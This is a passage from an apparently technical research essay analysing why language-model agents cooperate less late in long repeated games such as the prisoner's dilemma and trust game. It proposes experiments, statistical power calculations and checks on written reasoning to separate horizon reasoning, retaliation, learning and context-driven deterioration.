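Llama-4-Scout was an exception. Its groups with two long histories and one short one cooperated 90.1 per cent of the time, more than groups with only short histories (82.6 per cent) or only long ones (45.8 per cent). Cooperation in the all-long groups had a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. A few early defections may have determined how each run went, but coherence decay can also produce such wide variation.

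### Play without written reasoning

Asking the models for a choice without any written reasoning often, but not always, raised cooperation. The table shows some of the results with 80 visible rounds.

| Model and game | With reasoning (%) | Without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 6.9 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 8.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 20.6 | 25.3 |
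| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 53.0 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning amplifies the curse because it lets a model list past defections and justify retaliation. They highlight each model's most affected game, which for Llama-3.3-70B is the trust game. But without reasoning, that model never defected in those runs, so its record contained no defections to retaliate against. The 93-point difference therefore shows that reasoning changed how the model played, but not that it made the model less forgiving. Testing that would require giving both versions the same record of defections.

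Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's result is also less dramatic than it looks. With reasoning, it averaged 3.97 points a round in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each earn 5 a round if both always claim 5, and 2 if both always claim 2. It seems to have settled on claims of 4, which count as defection but still give both players fairly high scores.

GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also fell without written reasoning, from 96.8 per cent with two visible rounds to 25.3 per cent with 80. The GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, so they may still have reasoned when told to output only the action. We also can't assume that other models cooperate by default when they don't reason. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas with or without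 reasoning.

The kind of reasoning a model does may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning about future benefits, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate then rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game, and from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which was not in the training data. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the record shows. Playing it against a program that always defects would help show whether it did.

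Ordinary post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text prediction, may work in the opposite direction. *Coopshift* (2026) compares histories of 2 and 40 rounds at successive stages of post-training and concludes that post-training strengthens the memory curse.

### Caution, a grudge or copying

Retaliation can be reasonable, as it is against a partner who always defects, and an agent that retaliates can still forgive. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters made an opponent defect in round six. The agent retaliated at once but cooperated again after the opponent made a conciliatory move in round seven. GPT-4, a much older model, was less forgiving in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), where it mostly defected once its partner had defected.

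Never trying to cooperate again is harder to justify when the game is likely to continue. In the trust game, an agent stuck in joint defection earns 4 points a round but could earn 10 through joint cooperation. Offering to cooperate for one round loses at most 4 points, while restoring cooperation permanently would add 6 points in each of the 99 rounds the agent can expect. The offer is therefore worthwhile if it has about a 1 per cent chance of working. Yet in round 256 of a trust game with a long history, Gemma-3-12B predicted that its partner would keep defecting and concluded that there was no reason to change. With a two-round history, the same model had switched to cooperation in round three to break a run of defections.

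After many failed offers to cooperate, an agent might be right to put the next offer's chance of success below 1 per cent. But when both players are copies that reason this way, each treats the other's caution as proof of hostility. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) also gives some grounds for calling such caution excessive, because it proves that strategies that can end in permanent defection lack a form of robustness in an evolving population.

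A long memory doesn't have to lower cooperation. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) describes strategies that react to a partner's last several moves and can still sustain full cooperation. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which players with more complex strategies often lose out to those with simpler ones, but everyone does best if all use the complex ones. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), giving a Gemini model its full interaction history instead of none raised the rate at which agents did favours for one another from 71 to 87.5 per cent, while GPT's rate fell slightly and DeepSeek's barely changed.

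The agent might also be continuing a pattern in the text without judging its partner. In round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning was only a line from the record showing that all three players had defected. The model then defected. This looks like copying, although a model that had already decided to defect could write the same thing.

Most of these records can't be used to tell whether an agent is copying its own past moves or retaliating, because both players made the same moves. An experimenter could instead show an agent a history in which it always cooperated and its partner always defected. An agent that copies its own moves would then cooperate, while one that retaliates would defect. The experimenter could also tell the agent that the old record comes from games with a different partner, since a grudge against that partner would give it no reason to punish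 the new one.

### People with limited memories

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied how much of their history with a partner people could see. They put 368 students into anonymous groups of eight and changed partners every round. Before choosing, each student saw what had happened in their most recent encounters with the current partner, from none to four depending on the session. The students couldn't tell who the partner was, so they knew nothing else about that person. They knew that the experiment would stop at a random point between rounds 150 and 200, and the researchers analysed only the first 140 rounds to avoid end-game effects.

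With no history, cooperation fell to about 10 per cent. With two past encounters, it averaged about 60 per cent over the second half of the rounds analysed, significantly more than with none or four. The language models also cooperated more with a short history than with none, and many cooperated less as the history grew longer.

Ma and colleagues found that a partner's past defections influenced people more than past cooperation did. Their model gives the chance that a conditional cooperator cooperates as

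$$\left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^{0.0969L}\left(1-0.3001^L\right),$$

where *L* is the number of visible encounters and *n* is the number in which the partner cooperated. If the partner always cooperated, lengthening the history from two encounters to four raises this chance from 91 to 99 per cent. If the partner cooperated half the time, it falls from 80 to 76 per cent. So a longer record strengthens trust in a reliable partner and weakens it in an unreliable one.

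Liu and colleagues describe people in this experiment as overwhelmed by an excessively long memory, but nobody saw more than four encounters. Cooperation with four was still above 50 per cent, whereas some language models' cooperation collapsed with 80. Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel, in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, also found a case in which strongly limited memory helps, though in an evolutionary model rather than with people. In every session with some history, the students' cooperation dipped at first and then rose to more than 50 per cent by the end, the opposite of a late drop.

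## Which observations separate horizon reasoning from deterioration?

A late drop in a language-model agent's cooperation has at least five possible causes, and no single observation distinguishes all of them. The tables below show the results to expect from each cause in eight tests, for an agent whose cooperation has already fallen late in an ordinary game. Horizon reasoning means using the payoffs and the number of rounds left to work out which choice earns more. Learning here means learning from a record that the agent carries from one game to the next.

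| Cause | 1. Vary the game's length | 2. Reveal or move the end | 3. Announce more rounds, clear the record, or both | 4. Short game after long irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon reasoning | Curves match on rounds remaining | Drop follows the end | More rounds restore cooperation | Normal play |
| Last-round rule | Drop only in the labelled last round | Drop follows the label | More rounds restore cooperation | Normal play |
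| Learning | Drop moves earlier from game to game | Drop stays a learned distance from the end | Clearing also undoes the learning, if it deletes the earlier games | Normal play |
| History-driven retaliation | Curves match on defections recorded | No change | Clearing restores cooperation | Normal play |
| Coherence decay | Curves match on rounds played | No change, unless the message refocuses the agent | Clearing restores cooperation | Errors from the start |

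| Cause | 5. Same history length, new content | 6. Cooperating pays in the last round | 7. Questions about the game | 8. Invalid moves and spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon reasoning | Drop remains after a cooperative record | Cooperates in the last round | Correct answers | Few invalid moves, similar runs |
| Last-round rule | Drop remains | Defects anyway | Answers may be correct, but play ignores them | Few invalid moves, similar runs |
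| Learning | Drop moves if earlier games ended differently | Adapts after some experience | Correct answers | Few invalid moves |
| History-driven retaliation | Cooperation returns when defections disappear | Defects if the partner has defected | Correct answers | Few invalid moves, but runs may diverge |
| Coherence decay | Little change | Little response to the payoffs | More errors as the run goes on | More invalid moves, wide spread |

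### Changing the length of the game

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by running the same game for 10, 20 and 40 rounds and comparing the cooperation curves. The curves match when aligned at the last round if the approaching end causes the drop, and when aligned at the first round if the cause builds up during play.

The invented figures below show how this works, including when two causes operate together. Agents that have lost track of the game choose at random, so half of them cooperate in any round. The others cooperate in every round except the last.

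- **End only:** nobody loses track, but 30 per cent of agents defect in the last round.
- **Deterioration only:** in every ten rounds, 60 per cent of the agents still on track lose it. The end has no effect.
- **Both:** in every ten rounds, 20 per cent of the agents still on track lose it. A quarter of those who remain on track defect in the last round.

| Agents cooperating, % (invented data) | Round 10 of 10 | Round 10 of 20 | Round 10 of 40 | Round 20 of 20 | Round 20 of 40 | Round 40 of 40 |
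|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End only | 70 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Deterioration only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 58 | 58 | 51 |
| Both | 70 | 90 | 90 | 66 | 82 | 60 |

In a ten-round game, all three groups finish at 70 per cent cooperation. The longer games separate them because round ten is no longer near the end, so only deterioration affects cooperation there.

When both horizon reasoning and deterioration operate, 90 per cent of agents cooperate in round ten of a longer game. Agents that have lost track cooperate half the time, so the 10-point shortfall means that 20 per cent have lost track. In round ten of the ten-round game, cooperation is 20 points lower, at 70 per cent, because a quarter of the 80 per cent still on track stop cooperating when the game is about to end.

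The same subtraction at round 20 gives 82 − 66 = 16 points. In the 40-round game, cooperation falls by only about 11 points between rounds 39 and 40. Fewer agents can still count the rounds by then, though the end matters just as much to those who can. An experimenter who measured only the last-round drop might wrongly conclude that agents care less about the end of a long game.

This test can't separate deterioration from retaliation, because defections also accumulate as rounds pass. Embrey and colleagues calculated that players have more to gain from cooperating in a longer game, so cooperation may start at a different level.

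*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) illustrates why the comparison needs a round-by-round curve. It reports a collaboration task run for 10 and 30 rounds as well as the usual 20. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, but as the runs grew longer, OpenAI's o3 went from 15.2 completed tasks to 80.0, and from 44.1 messages per task to 19.1. The extra rounds apparently gave it time to recover from early confusion. A slow start like this could hide a late drop in a total over the whole run.

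### Revealing or moving the end

With a language model, an experimenter can stop a game after round eight, copy the full text, and add an announcement to one copy that round ten is the last and to another that round 30 is. Both copies contain the same past moves, so apart from chance, only the announcement can make the agents play differently in round ten. Horizon reasoning and a last-round rule both predict a drop in cooperation in the first copy only, whereas retaliation and decay predict similar play in both.

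However, the announcement might also remind a confused agent what it is doing, so a third copy should receive a message of the same length that repeats the end date the agent already knew. If this message also changes play, the reminder causes at least part of the effect.

Hiding the end altogether makes the results harder to interpret, because the agent may guess when the game will end. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents that didn't know the number of rounds seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-term play, and the pattern depended heavily on the model. Hiding the end can therefore add noise or change cooperation from the first round.

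Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing when it would end. Among valid answers, cooperation was about 94 per cent in the first two rounds and 90 per cent in the last five. An early version of the paper wrongly judged this against play with a known end. No group was told when the game would end, so we can't tell whether revealing it would have produced a drop.

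### Clearing, filling and rewriting the record

An announced restart and a cleared context are more informative together than separately. The experimenter copies agents that are about to defect in round ten of ten and gives each copy one of four prompts. Each prompt either keeps or deletes the record of earlier rounds, and either leaves round ten as the last or announces ten more.

| Cause of the drop | Record kept, last round | Record kept, ten more rounds | Record cleared, last round | Record cleared, ten more rounds |
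|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon reasoning or last-round rule | Low | High | Low | High |
| Retaliation or decay | Low | Low | High | High |
| Horizon reasoning with a wrong count that persists | Low | Low | Low | High |

An agent in the last row reasons about the end of the game but has lost count of the rounds in its long record. The announcement helps only if the experimenter also clears the record, so making either change alone would not reveal this problem.

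Clearing the record removes both its length and its content, so this test can't separate decay from retaliation. The prompt for a cleared last round is also odd because it describes round ten of a game with no visible history, and an agent might treat it as a single-round game. A short summary that leaves out who defected would make the prompt less odd, but it could also influence play.

Starting a short game after a long, irrelevant text isolates the effect of context length. In round one, the agent has no defections to punish and is not yet near the final round, so if it confuses the actions or payoffs, the long text is the likely cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) gives a reason to expect such errors. Five models' performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by between 13.9 and 85 per cent as the input grew, even though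 they could retrieve everything they needed. Performance fell even when the added input was only blank space.

But irrelevant text may be too easy to ignore. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) asked small models to find a four-digit code in a long text. When the filler was neutral, one model stayed at least 96 per cent accurate at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some giving a different code for the same item, the same model's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

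A game's history looks more like the similar statements, because it contains many lines about what each player chose and the agent must pick out the ones that matter now. An agent that plays normally after 50 pages of encyclopaedia entries might still struggle with 50 pages of past rounds. A better filler might be the record of a long coin-tossing game in the same format, which could distract the agent without revealing anything about the partner.

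The two papers also differ on how to measure the effect of length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* includes tests that hide the filler from the model but keep the gap it leaves. Yinuo Liu found that hiding filler this way lowered one model's accuracy on the code-finding task by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. The gap itself may therefore hurt performance. But visible blank space lowered the same model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent, so some kinds of length do seem to hurt performance.

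Many breakdowns in the vending-machine runs began with the agent's own mistake, and inert filler cannot reproduce that kind of breakdown. To test for it, the experimenter would have to insert a small error into the record and see whether the agent recovers.

Changing the content of a history while keeping its length fixed tests retaliation more directly. Liu and colleagues restored cooperation by replacing real rounds with invented cooperative ones. This result alone doesn't rule out strategic play, because a strategic agent should also respond to the history, since cooperation is worth more with a reliable partner. The experimenter can address this by putting each nine-round history into two prompts, one for round 10 of 10 and another for round 10 of 20. Comparing choices across histories then shows the effect of past play, separately from the effect of the game ending, which appears as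 a difference between the two prompts.

### Changing the last payoff

Suppose the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma change in the last round only. In that round, a cooperator earns 3 points if the partner cooperates and 2 if the partner defects, while a defector earns 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. Cooperating then earns one point more than defecting, whatever the partner does.

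An agent that calculates should cooperate in the last round, while one that follows a last-round rule should defect. If the calculating agent works back another step, it should also realise that a self-interested partner will cooperate in round ten whatever happens in round nine. That makes round nine the last round in which defection pays, so we should see cooperation dip there and then return, a pattern that none of the other four causes predicts.

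Qwen3-235B skipped its last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' payments were enough, which shows how a rule can fail when the payoffs change. But an agent can cooperate in the changed round because it always cooperates. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,000 games with scripted partners, and the model played exactly optimally in only 186. In all of those, the best play was the equal share that most of the models tended to pay anyway.

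These habits sometimes persisted even without a reason to pay. When the risk of a catastrophe was zero, a payment could only lose money. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but the other four models' average payments ranged from 18.0 to 37.4 of their 40 units. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) similarly cautions that a cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs records what agents did, not the rule behind it. Experimenters therefore need some final rounds in which cooperation earns more and others in which defection does.

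The agent might also overlook the changed payoffs, and its behavior would then look as if it were following a last-round rule. Printing the payoffs next to the request for a choice reduces this risk but also makes them seem important. Asking the agent to state the payoffs afterwards, in a separate copy of the game, can show whether it noticed the change.

### Asking what the agent knows

An experimenter can pause a game and ask the agent, in separate copies of the game, what each combination of choices earns, how many rounds remain, and which choice would earn more against a partner that repeats the agent's last move. Each question has a definite answer, so asking them at the start, middle and end can show whether the agent's understanding of the game gets worse or whether it never understood the rules.

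Answers to questions that test the agent's understanding should be kept out of the game, because answering may refocus the agent. Huynh and colleagues took this precaution when they asked models about the value of two plans. They also describe an earlier audit that checked whether models could recall the rules, follow the state of the game and calculate payoffs. Models could recall the rules correctly and still calculate expected payoffs poorly, so a question about the rules isn't enough to test understanding.

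Wrong answers that become more common late in a run are good evidence of deterioration, but correct answers are weaker evidence of horizon reasoning because a model may not act on them. Huynh and colleagues treat a mismatch between a model's answers and its actions as a gap in behaviour, not as evidence of what the model computes.

### Invalid moves and uneven runs

Invalid moves, such as answering in the wrong format or choosing an option that doesn't exist, suggest that an agent has lost track of the game rather than defected strategically. Experimenters should report these moves separately for each round and never count them as defections.

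Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a false decline in cooperation in their own data, caused by recording empty answers as defections. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and one reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking, often used them all before it reached a choice. This happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 prisoner's dilemma choices. Recorded cooperation across the seven models fell to 76 per cent, although it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent among valid answers.

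Empty answers lower the whole curve, and they make it fall over time if they become more common as the record grows. They can also make a model look better than it is. In a separate auction game, the program replaced unusable answers with the game-theoretic bid. It did so for 88.8 per cent of Kimi K2 Thinking's answers, so the model appeared to bid perfectly even though it had mostly failed to bid.

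An invalid move doesn't always mean the agent has deteriorated. Here, the experimenters' limit caused the invalid moves. Repeating some late rounds with a higher limit would show whether the agent could have answered.

A wide spread between runs is also ambiguous. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the traveller's dilemma with 40 visible rounds averaged 34.2 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. This implies that one run was mostly cooperative and the other two mostly were not. Either deterioration or lasting retaliation could produce such a split, and three runs are far too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

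### How many runs are enough?

Suppose each run gives one yes-or-no result, such as whether the agent cooperates in the last round. The experimenter expects 60 per cent cooperation in one arm (one version of the experiment) and 40 per cent in the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.6-0.4)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.48}{0.04}\approx94.1$$

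runs, which rounds up to 95. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance.

Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Distinguishing 70 from 60 per cent takes about 353 runs in each arm. The four-prompt test above needs about 190 runs in each cell to detect whether clearing the record changes the announcement's effect by 20 points, because that comparison combines the random variation in all four cells.

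The observations must be independent runs, not rounds within a run. The agent sees its earlier choices and its partner's replies, so one accidental defection in round two can cause defections in all eight later rounds. Counting those nine defections separately would treat one accident as nine pieces of evidence.

If any two choices in the same run have a correlation of 0.5, ten rounds carry as much information about the average as

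$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.5}\approx1.8$$

independent choices. Ten runs of ten rounds would then be worth about 18 choices, not 100. Players in the same game also influence one another, so Huynh and colleagues treat the whole game as the unit of analysis. They and Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole games from their data, which keeps the connected choices together.

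Separate runs may add little information. If a model always gives its most likely answer and plays against a fixed program, 95 runs may be nearly identical. To make them differ, the experimenter can let the model's answers vary or change details such as the partner's moves and the option labels. Runs that branch from the same past game share its history, so the analysis should compare them within that game and count it once.

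### What written reasoning can prove

An agent's written reasoning can reveal an error that can't be seen from its choice alone. In the shared-pool game, the calculations showed that agents divided the whole pool when they should have divided only the sustainable half. Written reasoning is less useful for determining which of several true statements led to a choice.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros compared choices whose written explanations mentioned the game's length or its chance of ending with choices whose explanations did not. The next table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in each group, with the number of explanations in brackets.

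| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini models, end mentioned | Gemini models, end not mentioned | OpenAI models, end mentioned | OpenAI models, end not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.2 (696) | 85.3 (381) | 92.9 (380) | 87.1 (272) |
| 25% | 62.5 (120) | 81.6 (98) | 81.8 (55) | 78.4 (74) |
| 10%, with a random player always present | 93.4 (213) | 13.6 (22) | 89.2 (120) | 72.9 (59) |

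With a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini models cooperated less when they mentioned the end, as expected if thinking about the end encouraged defection. But when a random player was always present, they cooperated far more when they mentioned it. The partner's behaviour may explain part of this. After a run of defections, an agent may write only about its partner, while in a game with few defections it has more reason to discuss the future. The second comparison also rests on only 22 explanations that didn't mention the end.

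A reference to the end of the game may not support the choice that follows. In a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending, an OpenAI model's explanation included that chance, but the model cooperated because doing so might build trust if the game continued. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that defection appeared in up to about 90 per cent of some models' explanations, yet those models still cooperated at high rates.

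Written reasoning can still influence the choice. Liu and colleagues often saw different play when they asked models to answer without it. An experimenter could test a particular reason by editing it. For example, if an agent writes that two rounds remain, the experimenter could change the number to 20 in a copy and let the agent finish its answer. If it then cooperates, the number in the text affected the choice. If it still defects, the stated reason may have mattered little, or the agent could have noticed that the edited number contradicted the prompt.

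### Games the model already knows

Affonso randomised the option labels, but a model may still recognise the prisoner's dilemma from payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and recall the standard advice for the last round.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised strategies had limited use in their tournaments, because the chance of a game ending varied and the models faced unfamiliar opponents. This makes it less likely that a model copied a complete strategy, but it could still have memorised the rule that cooperation makes sense in long games and defection in short ones. Teo explains Qwen 2.5's play in a similar way.

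Changing how the game is described can help separate the two explanations, though models respond differently. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rewrote the instructions for a bluffing game while trying to keep the incentives the same. GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate when it held a low number rose from 8 per cent to 65–67 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59 per cent. Only the original instructions used the word "bluff", and the new versions also displayed the legal moves more clearly, so we can't tell which change affected GPT-4o mini. A model might likewise appear to have a last-round rule under one description but not another.

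An experimenter can make recall less useful by combining an unfamiliar story with new payoffs and an unusual number of rounds, but the best safeguard is a last round in which the textbook answer loses points.

An agent that recognises the game as a test might cooperate because it thinks the experimenter wants it to, or defect because it thinks the test is about game theory. If this changes play equally in every arm, comparisons between arms remain useful. But a strange final payoff or a sudden announcement may reveal the test only in the arms that include it, which could bias those comparisons.

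Huynh and colleagues found that, at zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid an average of 18.0 units with neutral wording, but 0.3 when an added opening described a paid experiment and stated that only its own cash payoff mattered. The explicit goal is probably the main reason for the difference, but the opening also identified the game as an experiment, so the two effects are hard to separate. Running one version that only mentions the experiment and another that only states the goal would show how much each contributed. Asking a copy of the agent afterwards what it thought the game was testing would also help, as long as the experimenter compares the answers between arms.

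### When the agent reasons from a wrong count

Horizon reasoning and deterioration can occur in the same decision. An agent may correctly work out that defecting is to its advantage in the last round but wrongly believe that the last round has come. Qwen3.7-Max did something similar in its online shop when it stopped filling empty places because it had the wrong closing date.

To detect miscounting, the experimenter can ask copies of the agent at several points in the game how many rounds remain, then plot cooperation against their answers instead of the true number. Suppose an agent in a 20-round game defects in round 14, and its copy answers that no rounds remain. If agents usually defect when they believe the end has come, they are miscounting the rounds but can still reason about the end.

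Another check is to print the correct number of remaining rounds immediately before each choice. If the drop then moves from round 14 to round 20, the wrong count caused its timing. If the agent still defects in round 14, either something else caused the defection or the agent can't use the number even when it is shown. Repeating the questions about payoffs and the best reply in that round would help tell these possibilities apart.
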